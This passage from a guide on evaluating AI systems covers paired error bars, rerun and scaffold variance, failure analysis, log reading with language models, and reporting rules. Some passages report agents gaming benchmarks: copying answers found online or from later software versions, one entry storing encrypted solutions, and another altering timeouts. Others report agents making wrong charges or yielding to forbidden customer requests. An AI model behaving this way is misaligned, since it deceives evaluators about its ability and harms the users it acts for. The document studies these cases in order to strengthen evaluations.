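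Many papers give an error bar for each score separately. A reader who combines the two as if they were independent gets

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27)/500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points, and an interval from −2.6 to 8.6. This is too wide because it allows for the possibility that one method happened to get easier items, which can't have happened when both took the same test. In general,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

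and the covariance is positive when both methods tend to succeed on the same items.

A paired comparison needs item-level results, which many leaderboards don't publish. Without them, the standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the standard error of the difference between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the two are close on many benchmarks. In the example here, the estimate would be √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.0 points. The true figure of 1.6 is lower because the two methods agree more often than two typical models do.

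Both formulas assume that the items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP was three times as large. Running 500 items five times doesn't produce 2,500 independent items either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which asks each question in several wordings, therefore keeps all the wordings of a question together when resampling. It also cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors usually reported for language models are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for paired and clustered calculations.

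### These tasks, or all such tasks

Readers can't tell from one run of each method whether the 40 fixes and 25 breaks would happen again. If both methods give the same answer every time, the new method is certainly 3 points better on these 500 items, and the only doubt is whether it would be better on 500 others. But the methods could also be equally good on every item, with the changes due to randomness, in which case a second run might favour the old one.

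Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, give names to the two quantities at stake. Their report, which the US standards agency NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items that might have been in it. Wang expresses the same idea as a sum:

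total variance = variance between items + variance between repeated answers to one item.

Repeated runs reduce only the second part. That is enough for benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed. For generalized accuracy, the first part remains, and only adding more items reduces it.

Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how much results vary between questions and between repeated runs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, compares two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which the models averaged about 83%. On questions about tables of penguins, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. On questions about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less between questions, but answers to the same question varied more. Extra runs would therefore do more to make the score precise on the fallacies task, while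 extra questions would do more on the penguins task.

The usual standard error, the standard deviation divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. This method requires more assumptions about the data, some of which researchers can check.

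The choice between the two depends on the claim. Someone with a list of ten unsolved maths problems cares about those ten. A company that calls its agent "better at coding" is making a claim about tasks outside the benchmark, so it needs an interval for generalized accuracy. Wang criticises the error bars published with an earlier version of Terminal-Bench because they covered only the variation between runs. That version had 89 tasks, so the choice of tasks also added substantial uncertainty.

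Even a correct interval for generalized accuracy applies only to test items that the same process could have produced. For example, when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, accuracy fell far more than the old scores' standard errors would suggest.

### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest test of reruns in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, and repeated each configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

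Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Chips round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the arithmetic and on which other requests the server is handling. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second fixed the bug.

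Ordinary statistics give the number of runs each agent needs. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain to detect, then for the 5% level and an 80% chance of success,

runs per agent ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ/δ)².

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 2 runs per agent, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. The formula covers only variation between runs on the same 500 bugs, so 9 runs per agent can establish a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified but not on bugs in general.

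The average also hides how dependable an agent is. DeepSWE, one of the three models, solved 34.4% of the bugs on an average run in one scaffold. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 on the same task in another. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than an equally accurate one that fails unpredictably, because users can learn which tasks not to give it. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to distinguish consistent failures from unpredictable ones.

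Scores on small tests vary much more. AIME'24, a popular test of mathematical reasoning, has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small models on it with 20 seeds each. The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. If the answers are independent, the true standard deviation of a score on 30 questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and the largest in the paper's AIME'24 table is 8.9.

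They then retested published training methods with ten seeds. The three Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. Other gains survived the retest. DeepScaleR, which used reinforcement learning on the same starting model, reached 37.0%, and on the following year's problems it scored 30.3%, compared with 22.3% for the starting model. OpenThinker, trained on worked solutions from a larger model, scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for its starting model, and kept a similar lead on the newer problems.

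### Changing the settings, the scaffold or the prompt

The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues also shows how settings can change the order of the models. DeepSWE is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents, and its developers trained it in a scaffold called R2E-Gym. The other scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal one that the researchers wrote themselves. These are averages over ten runs:

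| Model | R2E-Gym, recommended temperature | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | nano-agent, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 34.9% | 35.4% | 63.8% |
| DeepSWE | 34.4% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9% | 22.3% | 16.4% |

In the first column, the extra training appears to have gained DeepSWE more than 10 points over Qwen3. At temperature 0 in the same scaffold, DeepSWE is 3 points behind. DeepSWE and Devstral-2 are effectively tied in the first column, but in the last one Devstral-2 leads by 43 points. None of these differences comes from an unlucky run, because averaging over ten runs leaves an error of only about half a point. (GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the scaffold in the same way.)

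Giving every model the same temperature does not guarantee a fair comparison. Temperature 0 lowers DeepSWE's score in R2E-Gym by 15 points but does not lower Devstral-2's. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy could vary by up to 15 points as they raised the temperature from 0 to 1. They recommend finding the best temperature for each model and then using it for all tasks. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behavior and may change its average score.

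Prompts are harder to test because no complete list of reasonable wordings exists. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared rewording with rerunning on 150 tasks that check whether a model calls the right software function with the right inputs. Three models did each task ten times at temperature 0. Across those runs, only one task changed between right and wrong for the first model, three for the second and four for the third. The researchers then made four harmless changes to the prompts, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools.

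They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but this compares the standard deviation of the change on a single task, for rewording, with that of the change in the whole score, for rerunning. The whole-score figure is about √150, or 12, times smaller than a single-task figure would be, because luck on 150 tasks mostly averages out. Using the single-task figures for reruns in the paper's appendix, rewording caused about four times as much variation as rerunning for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7 times as much for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about the same for Llama 3.3 70B.

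Changing the prompt's wording moved a model's average score by at most 2 points, because each new wording fixed about as many tasks as it broke. A 2-point shift can still matter when two methods score close together. The best check is to test both methods on the same set of wordings and see whether the gain stays positive with each one.

The audit's advice to do fewer reruns applies to short tasks like these. The coding agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study made about 31 tool calls per attempt, and one different word near the start could change the rest of the attempt.

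### Changing the machine

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same tests on five computer clusters and found that average AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Some of this was probably chance. With ten seeds and a standard deviation of about 6 points, the highest and lowest of five averages would differ by about 4.5 points even if the hardware made no difference.

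The evidence from coding agents is firmer, and the cause is easier to see. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommended how much memory and processing power to allow for each task, but testers enforced this differently. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, tested the same Claude model in the same scaffold at six resource levels. When the recommended amounts were strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed from infrastructure errors, often because the system stopped a program that briefly exceeded the memory limit. Allowing three times the recommended amounts reduced these errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway.

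With no limits, the score was 6 points higher than under the strict limits. Almost 4 of those points came from raising the limits beyond the threefold level. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points over that range, so the extra resources must have helped the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. On one task, which involved fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages and ran out of memory under tight limits. Others wrote the calculation from scratch and needed little memory.

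Averaging over repeated runs wouldn't remove this effect, because a memory limit affects every run in the same direction. Using one machine for every model makes the comparison fairer, but the amount of memory still favours one style of working over another. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's approach of giving tasks enough headroom that the limits no longer affect the scores, and now allows eight hours for every task.

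Anthropic suggests treating leads below 3 points on such benchmarks with scepticism until the setups are documented and matched. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it comes mostly from one benchmark and one company's models. On 227 SWE-bench problems, raising memory to five times the normal amount added only 1.54 points.

The choice of machine matters most when the score is a running time. Three recent benchmarks test how well agents can make real software faster by comparing the result with a reference patch, a change written by a human expert. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, replayed all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

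| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Task met the benchmark's own rules in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Some reference patches ran slower than the code they were meant to improve. On SWE-Perf, the typical patch made so little difference that small variations in timing could hide or reverse it, even though timings varied less than on the other two benchmarks.

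Passing all 12 replays is a demanding standard. A patch that met the rules 95% of the time would pass all 12 only 54% of the time, so although only 39 GSO tasks passed, the other 63 aren't necessarily worthless. Most of GSO's patches produced large speed-ups that a change of machine didn't reverse. The conclusion for SWE-Perf is much worse, because we can hardly say that an agent matches an expert's improvement if that improvement is too small to measure.

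### Scoring the same outputs again

The same study tested two scoring rules on saved results, without running any agents. GSO counts the share of tasks on which an agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up on each task by the reference's speed-up, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean:

score = number of tasks / sum of (1/ratio).

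An agent that matched the reference on all 498 tasks would score 1. If it matched the reference on 497 and had a ratio of 0.001 on the last, it would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33, so that one task would lower its score by two-thirds. For the eight agents on both leaderboards, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in SWE-fficiency's score.

Raising the minimum ratio to 0.5 changed the rank of six of the eight agents and reversed 8 of the 28 pairwise comparisons. A harsh penalty may suit a company that can't tolerate a severe slowdown, so neither minimum is right for every user. But when the winner depends on the minimum, it is too broad to claim that one agent is "better at optimising software".

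Correcting a benchmark doesn't always change who wins. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, report that repairs to 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points but left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged. (The next section covers how to find such faulty tasks.)

### Presenting the results

Miller suggests reporting the difference between two models' scores with its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between their item scores. For the 500-item example, the entry would read "+3.0 points, standard error 1.6, interval −0.1 to 6.1, correlation 0.68". Including the counts of 40 fixes and 25 breaks would let readers redo the calculation. The report should also specify whether the interval covers variation between seeds, between items or both, because "± 1.5" alone could mean any of these.

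A paper should report the result for each dataset beside the average. Suppose a method gains 0.5, 0.2, −0.3, 0.6 and 9.0 points on five datasets. The average gain is 2.0 points. Leaving out the fifth dataset lowers it to 0.25, while leaving out any other raises it to between 2.3 and 2.6. The method may be very good at whatever the fifth dataset tests, and the paper should make that narrower claim. The same check works for single tasks within a group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. If the group had five tasks or fewer, that one task would account for the whole lead.

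Reporting results separately creates more chances to find a false winner. If two methods are equally good, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent datasets will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which result they will base the claim on.

For a hyperparameter such as temperature, a curve of scores across a range of values is more informative than a single score. If the new method's curve stays above the old one's, the choice of temperature doesn't affect which method scores higher. If the curves cross, the paper needs to report where, and which values people are likely to use.

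### When repeated runs cost too much

One evaluation of Claude Opus 4.1 was expected to cost $20,000. At that price, running two agents nine times each would cost $360,000. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that cost is a problem, especially for university groups like their own.

Much of this work takes almost no extra compute, though, because pairing the items, allowing for clusters, leaving out datasets and changing the scoring rule all use results that the researchers already have. Detecting a large gain also takes few runs. By the formula above, a single run per agent is enough to detect a 10-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, if only variation between runs is considered.

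With a small budget, testing more tasks is usually better than repeating the same ones. Miller gives an example in which the chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. In that case, attempting 500 tasks once each gives a score with a standard error of 2.2 points, while attempting 100 tasks five times each gives a standard error of 3.4 points.

Once a team has used every task in the benchmark, the next best way to reduce the variance of a score is to repeat the runs. In Miller's example, a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repeats often help more when comparing two models, because similar models tend to do badly on the same items. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, with accuracy around 50%, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers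 this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A team limited to three runs per method can change the seed, prompt wording and machine together each time, using the same three combinations for both methods. It won't learn which change mattered, but it will see whether the gain survives all three. It can also repeat a random sample of tasks several times to estimate how much a full run would vary. Running the sensitivity tests on a cheaper model is riskier, because DeepSWE and Devstral-2 reacted very differently to the same change of temperature.

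If even that is too expensive, the developer can still publish the single run with its paired interval and item-level results. An accurate claim would be "scored 3 points higher in one run on 500 tasks, with an interval from −0.1 to 6.1". Anyone with a larger budget can add the missing runs later.

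## Analysing failures

A method can improve accuracy in every rerun and still introduce new errors. If it raises accuracy from 70% to 73%, it may fail on items the old method got right, or replace minor mistakes with serious ones. Some of its correct answers may also come from shortcuts. Failure analysis therefore examines individual cases, including those the system got right.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for analysing failures. One of its examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The overall accuracy also depended on whose faces were in the test, and would have been much higher with only light-skinned faces.

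Another of their examples is an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists, yet missed some cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the averages might replace its radiologists with the system, when using both would catch more cancers.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish each system's result on every item, together with features of the item that might affect performance. Outsiders could then check for weaknesses the developers hadn't thought of, without paying to run the system again. Such reporting was rare when they wrote. They cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results.

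Labelling items takes a lot of work, and small subgroups can differ by chance, so it helps to choose the important subgroups in advance and to check any surprising result on new items.

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose an airline tests an old and a new booking agent on the same 100 requests, and each handles 80 correctly. They both succeed on 68 requests and both fail on eight. The new agent fixes 12 of the old one's failures and breaks 12 requests that used to work. (The previous section explains how to test whether such counts differ by more than chance.) The airline then reads all the failures:

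| Failure | Old agent | New agent | Assumed cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy request to a human | 17 | 6 | $5 |
| Runs out of time, so a human takes over | 2 | 3 | $5 |
| Charges the wrong card or amount | 1 | 11 | $200 |

The old agent's failures cost $295 and the new agent's cost $2,245. The new agent makes ten more wrong charges and ten fewer cheap errors, so it is the worse choice whenever a wrong charge costs more than $5. The ranking therefore hardly depends on the prices I assumed.

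Real systems with similar scores can fail in different ways. TAU-bench Airline is a set of 50 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow the airline's written policy. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on this benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the policy forbade. That comparison used only 13 tasks, so the ratio is rough.

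### From a list of errors to a cause

A basic failure analysis has six steps:

1. Compare the two systems item by item, and list the items that the new one fixed, the items it broke and the items both failed.
2. Read a random sample of failures and a random sample of successes.
3. Note what happened in each case and group the notes into categories. Give each category a definition and an example, and include an "other" category.
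4. Have two people label a fresh set of cases separately, then measure how well they agree.
5. Count how often each category occurs among failures and among successes.
6. Change only the suspected cause, rerun the affected items and see whether they now pass.

For the second step, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding some unusual cases to the random sample. Successes that took suspiciously few steps may reveal a shortcut, and runs that nearly reached a limit may point to a problem with the tools or the task.

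The fourth step needs a measure that allows for luck, since two people who label at random will sometimes agree. The usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 TAU-bench Airline tasks to be faulty, and then discovered that a team at Amazon had already flagged 24. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, or 82%. By chance they would have agreed on 0.50 × 0.48 + 0.50 × 0.52 = 50%, so

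κ = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

Reading successful runs as well as failed ones prevents the common mistake of blaming failures on errors that occur in both. Kapoor and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found tool-use errors in 98% of the failed runs on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, and in all of the successful runs. Someone who read only the failed runs would probably blame the tool errors for the failures.

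*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) points to a more promising possible cause of failure, which is that agents approve faulty output. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash did this in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. But a run that is going badly contains more faulty output to approve, so part of the gap would exist even if better checking prevented no failures. Only a rerun with better checking can show whether it would prevent any.

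### Testing for a particular weakness

Researchers can also write test items for a weakness they suspect. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList for doing this with language software. It has three kinds of test:

- **Minimum functionality tests** use simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which a program should not classify as negative.
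- **Invariance tests** make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- **Directional tests** make a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message about an airline shouldn't make its rating more positive.

"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested two models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to recognise when two questions mean the same thing. Their accuracy on the standard benchmark was nearly equal, at 91.1% and 91.3%. BERT failed every test that asked it to distinguish someone's life before becoming, say, an agent from their life afterwards, while RoBERTa passed them all. But RoBERTa failed to distinguish pairs such as "Is she an advisor?" and "Did she use to be an advisor?" 97% of the time, compared with 62% for BERT.

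These failure rates don't show how often users would run into the problem, because researchers generate the sentences from templates. The rates can also reflect the test's setup. In a separate test of sentiment, BERT and RoBERTa failed on more than 80% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", while three commercial services failed on under 8%. But the two models had learned from examples labelled only positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral when the model was unsure. Still, in a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

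### Categories for agents

An agent can take hundreds of steps before it fails, so analysing the failure means reading the log of its instructions, the model's replies, the commands it ran and their results. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 14 failure types for teams of agents, known as MAST. The types fall into three groups. System design failures include ignoring the task's instructions and repeating finished steps. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information and ignoring what another agent said. Task verification failures include stopping too early and approving wrong results.

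The human labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. The labelled failures were also traced to a cause, and one targeted fix raised a system's success rate by 9.4%.

Such categories may be subjective, and later work gives this concern some support. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators used four categories derived from MAST to label the main cause of each failure. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two people, was only 0.62. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models could also give different reasons for a failure, even with the same final response and correct answer. Categories may not suit a new setting either. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three MAST types, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context.

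Annotators may well disagree about the main cause of a failure when a run contains several errors. For example, an agent may misread the instructions, then skip the check that would have caught the mistake. Researchers can let a run have more than one label, report the kappa for agreement between annotators, and avoid conclusions that depend on small differences between categories.

Other categories need little judgement, because software can detect them. In the study of prompt wording described earlier, Chen and colleagues also counted replies that the harness couldn't parse as a valid function call. These made up 30% of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, 7% for Llama 3.3 70B and under 1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B had 130 such replies in 1,500 attempts. If formatting was the only fault in all of them, fixing it would raise the model's score by 8.7 points, most of the roughly ten-point gap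 between the two Llama models. The true gain would probably be smaller, but a formatting fix is worth trying before concluding that the small model can't choose the right function.

*MASLab* (2025) gives a similar example for AgentVerse, a multi-agent system. When AgentVerse used a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors caused 53% of its failures on MMLU-Pro and 57% on a set of maths problems. A low score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that collaboration between agents doesn't help.

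### Using language models to read logs

Few teams can read thousands of long logs by hand. A language model can do a first pass using a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a log contains a given behaviour. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 through a tool called Docent to search 2,184 logs from four benchmarks. They found several things that the accuracy scores did not show.

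On AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the web, agents found the correct answer in eight cases, either in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The paper reporting these cases describes three of them, and in two the agent carried on without using the answer, so the eight scores were not necessarily all inflated.

TAU-bench Airline gives a run in which the agent charges the wrong card the same score, zero, as one in which it declines to help. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a simulated customer's booking with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the charge. In another, a version of the same model with more reasoning charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a simulated customer with a $1,000 budget.

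The most serious discovery was that the scaffold used in those runs showed the model worked examples that included items from the test itself. The scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the evaluations, and it discarded all the results from that scaffold. The credit-card cases therefore show what an agent can do wrong, but not how often it would happen in a sound test.

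Agents also met environmental barriers, such as a crashed browser or missing software. The paper's summary puts these at "roughly 40%" of failed tasks, but the detailed results vary:

| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

Some agents succeeded despite a barrier, so we can't conclude that these barriers caused 40% of failures. The large contrast on AssistantBench comes mostly from the rubric, which counted a barrier only if the run ended without a final answer. Kapoor and colleagues say they can't tell whether removing a barrier would have led to success or just to the next error. To find out, they would have had to save each run's state at the point of failure, correct the problem and continue from there, which they couldn't afford.

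### Checking the model's labels

People check a model's labels by reading a sample of the logs. Kapoor and colleagues measured precision, the share of flagged cases that are genuine, for three rubrics and got 0.87 on 49 logs, 1.00 on 31 and 0.94 on 36. These are good results, but none of the rubrics covered environmental barriers, so the percentages in the table come from unchecked labels. The team didn't measure recall, the share of genuine cases that the model flagged, because finding missed cases means reading many long logs that the model didn't flag.

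Kirgis and colleagues measured precision and recall when they asked models to find faulty tasks in TAU-bench Airline. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, and the researchers agreed with 23 of those (precision 0.66). They considered 25 tasks faulty in total, so GPT-5 missed only two (recall 0.92). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.96. Both models were therefore useful for producing a shortlist of faulty tasks but unreliable for counting them. Relying on GPT-5's labels would have led to a reported fault rate of 70% instead of 50%.

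Some behaviours are much easier to label accurately than others. Dubois and colleagues looked for runs in which agents refused a cybersecurity task. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, but a language model given a rubric matched the human labels on 99% of 400 samples. A single researcher supplied those labels, which is more acceptable for refusals than for a judgement such as why a plan failed. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label samples before seeing the model's answers.

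### Scores that changed after people read the logs

Reading logs can show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for TAU-bench tasks that fewer than 5% of runs solved, and for tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. Of the 25 faulty tasks they found, nine had an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solves five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 agents.

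For the average to double, agents must have scored about 1.6% on the faulty half. The search method partly guaranteed the increase, because it began with tasks that nearly all agents failed and would have missed faulty tasks that were too easy. But the researchers had a specific reason for removing each task, and the Amazon team had independently flagged 20 of the 25.

The same kind of audit prompted the Terminal-Bench 2.0 repairs mentioned in the previous section. Buchanan and colleagues used automated checks and a language model to find the 28 faulty tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, some relied on outside software that had since changed, some had instructions that didn't match the tests, and some allowed too few resources for a valid solution to finish. After the repairs, at least one agent had solved every task.

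Checking logs can also reveal that a score is too high. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* describes a coding benchmark in which some agents had looked up later versions of the software they were supposed to write. The company excluded those runs, blocked access to the later versions and reran the benchmark. It found no further copying in the new logs. The ranking changed, though some of the change could be chance, since scores vary a little between runs. The sixth step calls for this sort of targeted rerun.

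Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* says that an agent called OB-1 had encrypted solutions stored in its program. The organisers removed the agent from the leaderboard, and its developer apologised publicly.

Counting a success that an agent achieved through a shortcut is reasonable if the same shortcut would work in practice. A programmer who finds a published fix for a bug should use it. But an agent that copies the fix from a later version of the project has used something that won't exist when a customer asks for a new fix, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do that job.

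Even a solution that passes a benchmark's tests without cheating may be less useful than it looks. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. Many had problems with code quality or didn't follow the project's standards.

### Crashes, timeouts and memory limits

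Excluding runs that crash or run out of memory or time usually inflates the score, because harder tasks tend to need more time and memory. These runs often leave no answer to grade, so researchers may be tempted to exclude them.

Suppose system A solves 300 of 500 tasks, gets 100 wrong and times out on 100. System B solves 330 and gets 170 wrong, so it leads A by 66% to 60%. If A's developer leaves out the timeouts, A's score becomes 300/400, or 75%, and A appears to be ahead. ARC Prize kept o3's high-effort result off its leaderboard for a similar reason.

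Speed tests also need a rule for scoring failures. *HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to speed up scientific programs, and gave a speed-up of zero to any new code that failed to compile, crashed or produced the wrong output. If 80 of 100 programs become twice as fast and the other 20 crash, the average speed-up is 1.6 under this rule. Leaving out the crashes would raise it to 2.0. Counting each crash as 1, because a user would keep the original program, gives 1.8. Either 1.6 or 1.8 is defensible if the paper states the rule, but reporting 2.0 hides a fifth of the results.

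The cause of a crash affects how to count it. A system that exceeds the stated limits has failed, and changing the limits for one entrant makes the comparison unfair. OB-1's first entry on Terminal-Bench 1.0 had altered timeouts, and its developer said it hadn't known this was against the rules, then resubmitted. If the evaluator's machine breaks down, the fair response is to rerun the task, with the same policy for every system. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents stopped without an error message when a model's provider limited their requests, so the benchmark recorded an infrastructure problem as a wrong answer.

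When a rerun isn't possible, a report can give a range. If nobody knows why 100 of A's runs stopped, its score lies between 60% (if all of them would have failed) and 80% (if all would have succeeded).

Filtering can also remove the evidence that a failure analysis needs. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed incomplete runs before looking for problems that might have invalidated their evaluation. Removing these runs makes sense for a study of refusals, but they are among the first that someone should read in a general check of the evaluation.

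### Publishing results without giving away the test

Developers who publish test questions and full logs risk putting the answers into the next model's training data. The worry is realistic, since agents have found AssistantBench answers online. Logs can also contain private data or trade secrets. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results can't be public. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

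Much of the benefit is available without releasing the questions. A table with an item number, whether each system got it right, the type of failure, and the time and cost would let anyone count the items each system got right that another got wrong, or recalculate the score with crashes included. Outsiders couldn't check the failure types without the logs, so an independent evaluator would have to check them.

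Even a table showing only which of a model's answers were right can reveal the answers to a hidden test if people can submit as often as they like. On a multiple-choice test, someone could answer "A" to everything, see which items were right, then do the same with "B". Organisers can prevent this by limiting submissions, or by releasing item-level results only after they have retired the test.

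## Reporting rules of conferences, benchmark organisers and governments

Organisations that control publication have the most power to enforce reporting standards. ARC Prize and MLPerf decide which scores appear in their results, and conferences can reject papers. Governments have mostly published advice, but the EU legally requires some documentation.

### Conference checklists

In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, ran a reproducibility programme led by Joelle Pineau. The programme included a policy encouraging authors to release code, a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors to fill in when they submitted. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. The code policy probably contributed more to this rise than the checklist, because it dealt with code directly,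 but the two started together, so nobody can separate their effects.

NeurIPS later made the checklist part of the paper. Under its guidelines, NeurIPS desk-rejects (rejects before review) any paper without one. The checklist doesn't count towards the nine-page limit (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. They may answer "no" if they explain why, for example because error bars would take too much compute, so the checklist doesn't require them to run the experiments that a "yes" would need.

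ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, including ACL and EMNLP. It used to encourage authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility, but in December 2021 it replaced these with a single compulsory checklist. It based the new checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, and also drew on one that grew out of *Show Your Work*, a study of tuning budgets by Dodge and colleagues. The *Show Your Work* checklist was unusually specific about tuning, covering the range searched for each hyperparameter, the number of search trials, the method of choosing values and the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

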